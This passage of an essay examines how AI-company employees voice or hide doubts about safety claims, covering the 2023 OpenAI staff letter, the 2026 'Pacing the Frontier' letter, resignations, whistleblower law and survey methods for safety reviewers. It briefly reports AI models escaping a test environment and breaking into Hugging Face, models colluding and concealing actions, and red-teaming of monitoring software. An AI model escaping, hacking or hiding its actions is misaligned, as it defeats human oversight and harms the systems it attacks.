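Seven months earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman on a Friday, claiming that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter demanding that the remaining directors resign and reinstate him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

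Most employees could not check the board's claim, because the evidence concerned what Altman had told the directors. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about the company, Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The board failed to persuade the staff that he should go. An employee who had not heard such details could sincerely trust Altman, whom she knew, over directors who were strangers to her.

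Employees could sign the letter without trusting Altman much. The signers also asked for new independent directors and said that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. That wording committed nobody to leaving, although news reports described it as a threat to quit. Whatever she believed about Altman's candour, an employee might have signed because she thought the company would otherwise collapse. She might also have wanted to protect the value of her shares, since the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

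In May 2024, Toner described more direct pressure on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that employees had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned at once, and that people were scared to go against him. She had voted to dismiss him and was defending that decision, so her account is not neutral. It also doesn't show how many signers were afraid. Even if some were, most of the others could have been sincere in their support.

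The list of names could itself have created pressure. An employee who had not signed was one of hundreds when the letter had 505 signatures, but one of 23 when it had 747, and colleagues could easily work out who the 23 were. Some of them may have been on holiday. Nobody seems to have held a secret ballot or asked employees how many of their colleagues privately supported the letter, so of the three measurements, only the public one exists. One would expect near-unanimity whether everyone agreed or a large majority agreed and the rest did not want to stand out.

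### How one person can change the count

On the Monday, the number of signers rose from 505 to more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, a 1978 article by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes how each person who joins a group action can prompt others to join. Like the citizens in Kuran's model, each person acts only once the number of others acting reaches her threshold. Granovetter's example was a crowd on the edge of a riot, but the model also applies to employees deciding whether to voice a doubt.

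Suppose ten employees have these thresholds:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first speaks without waiting for anyone. The second needs one other person to have spoken, and now one has. Her remark brings the total to two, which is enough for the third, and so on until all ten have spoken. Now raise the second employee's threshold from 1 to 2:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first employee speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak first. An observer would see a lone malcontent here and a company in revolt in the other case. But nine of the ten employees are the same in both cases, and the tenth is only slightly more cautious in this one. All ten may have exactly the same doubts in both.

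If a harsh exit agreement raised each threshold by one, nobody would speak. Dropping the agreement would restore the original thresholds, and all ten would speak. This would look like a sudden loss of confidence in the company, even though no one had changed their mind.

In Kuran's account, a person's threshold falls if her private opposition grows or the penalty for showing it shrinks. He also pointed out that falsification can continue after a revolution succeeds, when former supporters of the old regime claim they always opposed it. So the last employees to speak out may have no doubts of their own and only want to be on the winning side.

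People may also have sincere reasons to wait for others. An employee who can't judge a safety claim might treat three colleagues' objections as evidence against it, as in an informational cascade. Granovetter's arithmetic is the same whether she is learning from her colleagues or is afraid to object without them. Researchers also can't observe thresholds directly, so they can easily choose a set after the fact that fits any outcome. The jump from 505 to more than 700 signatures fits the model, but it would also fit if employees had just read their messages at different times of day.

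### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then exceed people's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers that day and counted 1,134, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

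Several signers described their purpose in terms that fit the threshold model. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A belief is common knowledge if everyone holds it, everyone knows that everyone holds it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in different companies and countries saw that the others also wanted to slow down. In an earlier letter about military uses of AI, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees accused the US government of trying to divide the companies. They wrote that this strategy worked only "if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

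The published count could have encouraged later signers, but it can't have drawn in most of them. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported more than 1,000 signatures on the day of publication, about three-quarters of the total reached five days later. Any large cascade must have happened earlier, while the letter was circulating privately. To test for one, a researcher would need to know when each person signed and which names that person could see at the time.

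The signers were also a small minority of employees at their companies. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes Andrew Trask's calculation, which compares the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
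| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |

The figure for DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the 199 work in other parts of Google. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences, never heard of the letter or had no interest in it, so the silence of 96% of staff is no better evidence of private opinion than the signatures of 97% were in 2023.

### Why people may have signed

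That summer's news may explain the signatures more simply than hidden doubt does. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the breach appeared to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies. An employee who signed in July may have sincerely trusted her company's safeguards in June.

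Some signers said they were surprised. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI at Google, called the recent pace of progress a shock. His colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that the technology had surprised her every few months in recent years, no matter how often she updated her predictions. These comments suggest that opinions had changed with the evidence, but people sometimes misremember their earlier views. Only answers recorded before the summer could show how much opinions had changed.

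Employers' approval would also have made signing easier, and in some offices it may have been enough to get people to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did several of the company's founders, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Anthropic employees, who supplied almost half of the first day's signatures, were publicly agreeing with their boss. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold, but 62 people at Meta and 191 at Google had signed by the end of the day. Even they had some protection, since Meta's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety also signed.

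There seem to be no reports of anyone pressing employees to sign. The low share of employees who signed also counts against strong pressure across whole companies, although a manager could still have pressed a small team. The 267 anonymous signers are a little harder to explain. People trying to please an employer would probably have signed by name, and signers at Anthropic and OpenAI had no official disapproval to fear. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers or future employers. Anonymous signers made up 24% of the total, compared with 46% for the much smaller letter of 2024.

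The request was also mild enough for people with quite different opinions to support it. The signers asked for tools to slow AI down if necessary, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". thezvi considers the careful wording one of the letter's strengths, because people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. He also takes the signatures as unmistakable proof that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen, but that is hard to conclude from the signatures alone, since people could sign without holding that view.

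Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left comments, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that these signers disagree with one another, which their names alone would not show. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "a bit" conflicted because he distrusted governments with such powerful technology.

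None of this contradicts what the companies had claimed about the safety of their existing models. An Anthropic employee could believe everything in a system card and still want a way to slow the development of future models. Swante Scholz of Google came closer to criticising his employer when he wrote that he worried it was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. That worry concerns Google's strategy and does not mean he rejected its test results.

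### Resignations in the autumn

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It’s what we’ve all been saying," and added that it was "just public-facing now". Another approved, writing that Coxon had in effect "taken the group chat public".

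These messages are the most direct evidence in any of the cases that AI employees said things to one another that they did not say in public. They don't show pluralistic ignorance, because the chat's members had "all been saying" the same thing and so knew that they agreed. Members may still have misjudged what colleagues outside the chat thought. The chat was not anonymous, so some may have exaggerated their worries to fit in. The newspaper relied on a dozen employees at several companies, who were probably more concerned than most.

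Coxon had not been silent before he left either. He signed the July list, a mild public request, as did Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who announced soon afterwards that they had left Google DeepMind over similar concerns. All three made stronger statements later. Chughtai cited the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of what could go wrong with a more powerful system, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Engels cited reports of models colluding, hacking companies and concealing their actions. He had enjoyed his job, and he joined METR after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. New evidence seems to have mattered to both men, and neither account suggests that they had vouched for a claim they disbelieved.

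The company heads responded partly by agreeing. Two people who attended a staff meeting told The Irish Times that Altman had said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Six people also said that some workers were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Once a chief executive has called for caution, an employee who does the same risks much less. An increase in employees' calls for caution after mid-September would therefore be weak evidence that private worry had grown.

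Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October over the company's military work. She told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation" and that "you feel you are being watched", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*. Google replied that it has dedicated reporting channels and strict policies against retaliation. Liguori had worked there for three years, but her account of fear doesn't show what her colleagues were afraid to say. Her own objection was to how customers might use the technology.

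Liguori also said that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, who had resigned earlier that month over the same issue, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Some current employees then checked their contracts and found it too, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. If they had not known about the clause, it can't have caused their earlier silence. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some posted an emoji that read "1984".

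On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said that Google had removed the lifelong part from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts did not change. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but thought it was meant to intimidate people. Even an unenforceable clause can deter someone who fears that a court might uphold it.

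### Which doubts the law protects

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of a contract that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing or danger of certain kinds, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a threat to health and safety. Kirsch complained that the clause he had signed contained no exemption for protected disclosures. The act would override the clause for those disclosures anyway, but it would not protect every criticism of an employer.

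California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced AI models. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a recruiter or salesperson would not normally qualify. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and send them monthly updates on any investigation.

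The act forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law therefore covers some doubts about safety claims. One of the reviewers who had to sign that a model is safe probably has something she can report if she knows that the company left out a test in which the model helped someone make a dangerous virus. If she thinks the company has overstated inconclusive results, her protection may depend on how serious and unreasonable the overstatement is. If she just couldn't follow the summary, and suspects that nobody else could either, she has no evidence of a danger or a violation.

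SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not social media posts or interviews with journalists. It therefore would not cover Coxon's public criticism, though it might cover a private report of the same concerns.

Other protections have similar limits. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to reports of actual or reasonably suspected breaches of the act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would cover reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers from AI. The signers of the 2024 letter had complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Laws that cover dangers address part of that complaint, but an employee who merely lacks grounds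 for confidence in a claim still has to present her lack of knowledge as a suspicion.

Company policies can go further because they need not define wrongdoing in a way a court could apply. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches and said it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns in public. A reviewer could use the anonymous channel to report that the company had not run a required test. But if the company had run every required test and she still could not tell what the results meant, she would have no breach to report.

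## Practices that make it easier to say a claim is unchecked

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a model is safe has no danger to report, so whistleblower law does little to help her. Her employer can do more by changing how it asks for her opinion. It can collect her answer in writing before a meeting, tell her what her colleagues think, offer a "cannot judge" option, let her endorse only the part she checked, or assign someone to object. AI companies, conferences and evaluators already do some of these things. But no published trial seems to have compared AI evaluators working with and without one of these practices, so the best evidence comes from studies of students, husbands, survey respondents and accountants.

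### Written answers before the meeting

Asking people to write down their answers before a discussion stops them from copying one another. In the earlier example of an informational cascade, this practice would have given the board six hunches instead of two.

The simulation by Lütz and Wardil shows how much can depend on whoever speaks first. When an agent in a group of 20 decides to copy the others, and only one of them has spoken up so far, it follows that speaker with probability

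(1/20)^(1 − γ)

where γ measures how much influence a lone speaker has. The probability is 22% if γ is 0.5 and 74% if γ is 0.9. If nobody copies, every agent acts on its own inclination, which is what written answers are meant to achieve.

Machine-learning conferences already have reviewers write their reviews before they read anyone else's. But the area chair knows who wrote each review, so reviewers also need anonymity to be protected from disapproval.

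In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) measured how much anonymity changes the opinions people report. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with ten statements on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery, and five on less sensitive ones, such as import tariffs. A random half read that other students would see only aggregate results and that not even the researchers would match answers to names. The other half read that about 200 students would see their individual answers and that the laboratory's system already held their names. In fact, the other students never saw any names. An earlier survey had identified which answers students considered more acceptable on campus.

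In the first wave, in November 2019, public answers to the touchy questions were 0.24 standard deviations, or about half a point on the scale, closer to the acceptable end than private ones. Public and private answers to the dull questions did not differ significantly. Braghieri later ran two more waves, one of them at the university's San Diego campus, where students in the public group saw their own names on the screen. Across all 1,699 students, the gap was only about 0.13 standard deviations. The gap on individual statements ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 of a point, and most of these differences could have been due to chance.

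These results are a reason not to assume that a unanimous vote hides widespread private disagreement. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and half of a group would privately approve of a claim. A shift of 0.13 standard deviations would raise public approval to about 55%, or an average of about 0.3 extra approvals among six reviewers.

The small average hides larger changes among people who disagreed with the prevailing view. In the first wave, moderate and conservative students changed their answers much more than liberals did, and the difference between the two groups was one and a half times as large in private as in public. According to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university about the final study, public answers were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones. Braghieri measured this by how well the answers predicted characteristics such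 as a student's political affiliation. Other students tended to take the public answers as authentic when nobody mentioned social pressure. A board that relies on public answers may therefore get the average roughly right but miss a few strong objections, which are probably what it most needs to hear.

The gap could be larger among reviewers than among these students, who risked only their peers' disapproval, whereas an employee may fear for her job. But it could also be smaller, because whether a model is safe may be a less delicate subject than race. The students in the private group also may not have fully trusted the promise of anonymity, in which case the study underestimates how much people hide.

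Anonymity is hard to provide in a small team. In a group of six, the head of the safety office may recognise a colleague's phrasing, and if all six tick the same box, he knows how each of them answered. An outsider could collect the answers and pass on only the totals, but then the office can't ask whoever gave an alarming answer to explain it. Anonymous respondents also have little reason to take care, a problem the Bayesian truth serum tries to solve.

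### Hiding each answer in a count

Some people won't trust any promise of anonymity. The list experiment lets them answer a sensitive question without revealing their answer even to the researcher. As Quatember explains, respondents see a list of statements and report only how many apply to them, not which ones.

Suppose the organisers of a conference want to know how many reviewers have praised a proof they couldn't follow. They randomly divide the reviewers into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I wrote a review at the weekend". The other sees the same four and a fifth, "I praised a proof that I could not follow". If the first group reports an average of 1.9 true statements and the second reports 2.2, the difference is 0.3, so an estimated 30% of reviewers have done it.

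This protection makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If the counts in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between groups of size n is

√(1/n + 1/n)

For a team of 16 split into two groups of 8, the standard error is 0.5. An estimate of 30% would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −70% to 130%, which includes every possible percentage. With 500 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.06, and the interval runs from about 18% to 42%.

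Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) compared the results of all the list experiments they could find, published and unpublished, with those of direct questions. They found that people's reluctance to answer honestly typically distorts the results of direct questions by less than 10 percentage points, and in some areas hardly at all. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (2019), which combined 54 studies, similarly found that lists raised the share of people who chose the sensitive item by 8.9 points on average. Like Braghieri's results, these figures suggest that most people answer most sensitive questions honestly.

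If the distortion is that small, an ordinary question is often the better choice. Suppose 30% of reviewers have praised a proof they couldn't follow, and a direct question underestimates that share by 9 points. With 1,000 respondents, the typical error, counting both bias and chance, is about 9 points for the direct question and 6 for the list. With 200 respondents, the direct question's error is still about 9 points, but the list's rises to 14. The two methods are equally accurate at about 480 respondents.

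A large conference could therefore use a list experiment, but a safety team could not. Organisers also could not use the list to learn about any particular person, as *What Can We Learn with Statistical Truth Serum?* (2013) points out. The technique does not always protect people, because someone to whom all five statements apply would reveal this by answering "five", and so may say "four". Others may miscount, or may guess the purpose of the list and adjust their totals. There seems to be no published list experiment on people who evaluate AI.

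### Telling people what their colleagues think

An anonymous survey does little to reduce pluralistic ignorance if only management sees the results. The best evidence that publishing survey results can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where women needed the approval of a male guardian, usually a husband or father, to work. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, less than 15% of women and girls over 15 were in the labour market in 2017.

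Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 young married men. About 87% privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half the true figure. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. About 23% of the men who had not been told the figure chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had.

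Bursztyn and colleagues contacted the men again four months later. About 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% of the uninformed men. About 6% of the informed men said their wives had been to an interview, compared with about 1% of the uninformed men. In a separate experiment with a local company, telling women how much support there was for women working outside the home made them more willing to accept such work.

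The evidence is unusually good because the researchers measured private opinions, beliefs about other people's opinions, and a decision that required giving something up. They also randomly chose who learned the truth, so the information probably caused the difference. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working. But it found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family, so correcting one misperception does not necessarily correct related ones.

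Michael and colleagues told language researchers that only 17% of respondents believed in scaling, and Anthropic published how opinion originally split among sixteen of its employees. Neither reported whether anyone then spoke more freely. The Institute for Gender and the Economy suggests that employers experiment with how they report workplace survey results, but says more research is needed on whether such information will change behaviour as it did in Saudi Arabia.

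Publishing opinions encourages doubters only if there are more of them than people think. If fifteen of sixteen employees are confident that a model is safe, the sixteenth will learn that she is alone. Learning what others think also doesn't settle questions of fact. A Saudi man who learned that his neighbours shared his view on a question of values had one less reason to hide it. A reviewer who learns that half her colleagues can't follow the safety summary also has one less reason to hide that she can't either, but she knows no more about the model than before.

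### Strict and relaxed cultures

Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, argue that the best remedy depends on the culture. In "loose" cultures, which tolerate deviance, they recommend publicising accurate opinion polls and the benefits of change. In "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and penalise dissent, they recommend making dissent safer through anonymity or legal protection.

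Their recommendations come from a mathematical model, not from data. Each person chooses an action x, which is 1 for supporting a new norm, −1 for supporting the old one and 0 for silence. The action is worth

u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

where b is the benefit of the new norm, c is the cost of expressing any view, y is the person's private attitude and ỹ is what she thinks the average attitude is. The weights k₁ and k₂ show how much she cares about being true to herself and about agreeing with others. Gavrilets and colleagues assume that k₁ is larger in loose cultures and k₂ in tight ones.

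Take a reviewer with moderate doubts about an AI model (y = 0.6) who thinks that her colleagues are fairly confident (ỹ = −0.4). Let x = 1 mean voicing a doubt and x = −1 mean endorsing the model, and suppose that b is 0 and c is 0.2. In a loose office, with k₁ = 0.8 and k₂ = 0.3, voicing her doubt is worth

−0.2 + 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.16

which is better than silence, so she speaks. In a tight office, with the two weights exchanged, it is worth

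−0.2 + 0.18 − 0.32 = −0.34

so she does not. Endorsing the model is worth −0.06, slightly less than silence, so she says nothing.

Lowering c, the recommended remedy for a tight office, backfires in this example. If c falls to 0, endorsing the model is worth 0.14, so she publicly vouches for something she doubts. She loses c by expressing any view, sincere or not, so lowering it also makes pretending more worthwhile. Correcting her belief about her colleagues would work better. If she learns that they share her doubts (ỹ = 0.4) while c remains 0.2, speaking up is worth 0.30.

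Still, one decision is a poor test of a recommendation about how cultures change over time. Gavrilets and colleagues also assume that people in tight cultures learn less about others from what they observe, so the reviewer might not believe a published poll. Anonymity would probably also reduce k₂, because she would have nobody to please. If k₂ and c both fell to 0, she would voice her doubt. The Saudi experiment is harder to reconcile with the advice, because information changed behaviour in a country with strict rules about women's work.

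The model describes whole societies, and nobody has measured how tight AI companies are. A company that makes departing staff promise never to criticise it presumably resembles a tight culture more than a conference does.

Gavrilets and colleagues also found that pluralistic ignorance can arise in their model even when everyone is honest, because people change their own minds faster than they revise their beliefs about others. The gap between what people think and what others believe they think grows at first and then shrinks, so surveys taken at different times can give opposite impressions. In a field that changes as fast as AI, a poll of colleagues may be useful only if it is repeated often.

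### Questions that allow an honest answer

Anonymity doesn't help a reviewer much if none of the available answers is true. For Anthropic's staff survey, METR recommended a finer scale of probabilities, more participants, more neutral wording, and a description of each person's access to the model and how long they had it. Unlike most of the recommendations here, this advice was written for people who judge AI models. But it is based on METR's reading of one survey, since nobody has compared the original survey with an improved version.

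A "cannot judge" option would go further than METR's advice. Suppose sixteen employees estimate the chance that a model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five have no idea, eight say 1%, two say 10% and one says 60%. On a form that offers only "likely" and "unlikely", the five may well choose "unlikely", so the company would report fifteen reassuring answers out of sixteen. On the better form, the average estimate of the eleven who can judge is

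(8 × 1 + 2 × 10 + 60) / 11 = 8%

The company would also learn that nearly a third of the panel has no opinion and that one person strongly disagrees with the rest. Her reasons could matter more than the panel's average answer.

People could use "cannot judge" to avoid thinking, though this was not widespread in the language researchers' survey. Organisers also need to avoid penalising the answer, as happened in the programming experiment, where raters earned more for feigning certainty than for admitting ignorance.

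Percentages can look more exact than the thinking behind them. Someone who writes "1%" may not be able to say why it isn't 3%. A finer scale lets people express serious doubt but does not make them better forecasters.

Any check for misunderstandings should be as likely to find a mistaken "unlikely" as a mistaken "likely". Anthropic contacted only the five employees with worrying answers. It could instead have chosen eight of the sixteen at random to contact, before looking at the answers. On average, the eight would have included 5.5 of the eleven who answered "unlikely" and 2.5 of the other five, so corrections could have moved the result in either direction.

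Repeating an anonymous survey with a clearer explanation would avoid the pressure of a conversation and take the staff only a few more minutes, but the company still couldn't ask anyone to explain a strange answer.

### Opinions with stated limits

Financial auditors have long had standard ways of reporting that they couldn't check something. If an auditor has enough evidence and finds the accounts fair, she gives a clean opinion. Otherwise, under international auditing standards, her opinion depends on whether she lacked evidence or found misstatements, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects.

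| | Confined to part of the accounts | Affects the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found material errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who couldn't count the stock in one warehouse might write that the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effects of that gap. If a fire had destroyed most of the company's records, she would disclaim an opinion, which means stating that she can't give one. Neither statement accuses the company of misreporting.

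The form the six reviewers signed had no equivalent of the table's bottom row. If it had, the lawyer could have written, "The licence terms are lawful. I did not assess the virus trial." Some outside evaluators already work this way. METR rates a developer's argument separately from its conclusion, and Apollo's statement on Opus 4.6 was in effect a disclaimer. A Lean certificate is also limited in scope, since it covers only a formal statement.

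An auditor's disclaimer has consequences that an AI evaluator's does not. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion. Anthropic, by contrast, released Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had given no formal assessment. An AI evaluator may find it easier to admit that she doesn't know when the admission won't block a release, but the admission is then also easy to ignore. If a disclaimer could block a release, developers would have a reason to press evaluators for an opinion, or to hire evaluators who rarely disclaim one.

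Accountants also state how thoroughly they checked. A full audit offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material errors. A cheaper review offers "limited assurance", and the accountant reports only that nothing came to her attention to suggest the accounts were wrong. Many reports on AI models resemble the second kind. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported after three days of testing that it had seen no sabotage.

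In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The level would indicate how much confidence an audit can justify, but not whether the model is safe, because an auditor with excellent access could still reach a damning conclusion. Readers therefore need both the level and the auditor's conclusion. A press release that gave only the level could mislead people, and someone unfamiliar with the scale might take "level 1" to be the highest level.

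The accounting scholar Michael Power made a more general objection to audits in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. He described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services. Auditors often couldn't judge the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had systems for controlling it. The organisation then put its effort into producing records that auditors could check. In Power's account, these audits may comfort people without giving them much information about the quality of the work, and when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more audits.

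An AI company could respond to assurance levels in the same way, keeping perfect records of who approved each test while the tests measured little. Disclaimers can also become routine. If every report includes the same paragraph about the evaluator's limited time and access, readers will skip it. A specific limitation, such as "We did not test the model with tools", is harder to ignore because a reader can ask why not.

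Power interprets how institutions behave but doesn't measure how often audits fail, and some checks of AI companies have found real errors. In 2025, METR's list of questions led Anthropic to discover that it had given a wrong answer about its training. The list was useful because METR asked about particular facts and followed up on the answers. No experiment seems to have tested whether scoped forms make AI evaluators more candid.

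### Giving someone the job of objecting

A manager who suspects that people in a meeting are agreeing too easily can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. Everyone knows that the advocate is only doing her job, so in Kuran's terms, objecting does not damage her reputation.

Appointing a critic also makes her dissent much less informative. In the cascade example, a sincere hunch that the model is unsafe halves the odds that it is safe. An appointed critic objects whether the model is safe or not, so her objection leaves the odds unchanged. Only her arguments can change the odds, and her colleagues may not take those arguments seriously if they think she doesn't believe them.

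In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared appointed devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side. These were laboratory discussions, so they can't show what happens in a team whose members have worked together for years.

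A devil's advocate may still be better than no critic. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that groups generally made better decisions when someone criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. A safety committee often has to choose between an appointed critic and none, because a manager can't make anyone sincerely doubt a claim.

A manager can make sincere doubts easier to express by giving people an excuse for them. *Justifying Dissent* (2023) tested this on Twitter. Liberals could post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police, which risked making them look prejudiced. The tweet had two versions that linked to the same article, but one implied that the person posting it had read the evidence before taking a position. People were 11 percentage points more likely to post that version. The wording made no difference in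 two similar experiments on less stigmatised causes, which suggests that it worked by reducing the stigma.

A compulsory question on a review form, such as "What did you not check?", could provide a similar excuse. A reviewer who volunteers that she skipped the statistics may look lazy or hostile, but if everybody has to answer the question, she is only filling in the form. This is an extrapolation from political tweets, and it may not work if the safety office counts long answers against the reviewer.

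Companies could also reward dissent with money or promotion. That would encourage people to voice real doubts they have kept to themselves, but it would also encourage others to invent doubts, and a board would have trouble telling the two apart. This is less of a problem when a critic can demonstrate the flaw. The METR researcher who spent weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring software was assigned to do so, but the weaknesses were real regardless of what the researcher believed about the software. A company can safely pay for flaws that other people can reproduce. It is harder to design a reward for a reviewer who studies the summary and honestly concludes that she can't tell whether it is correct.
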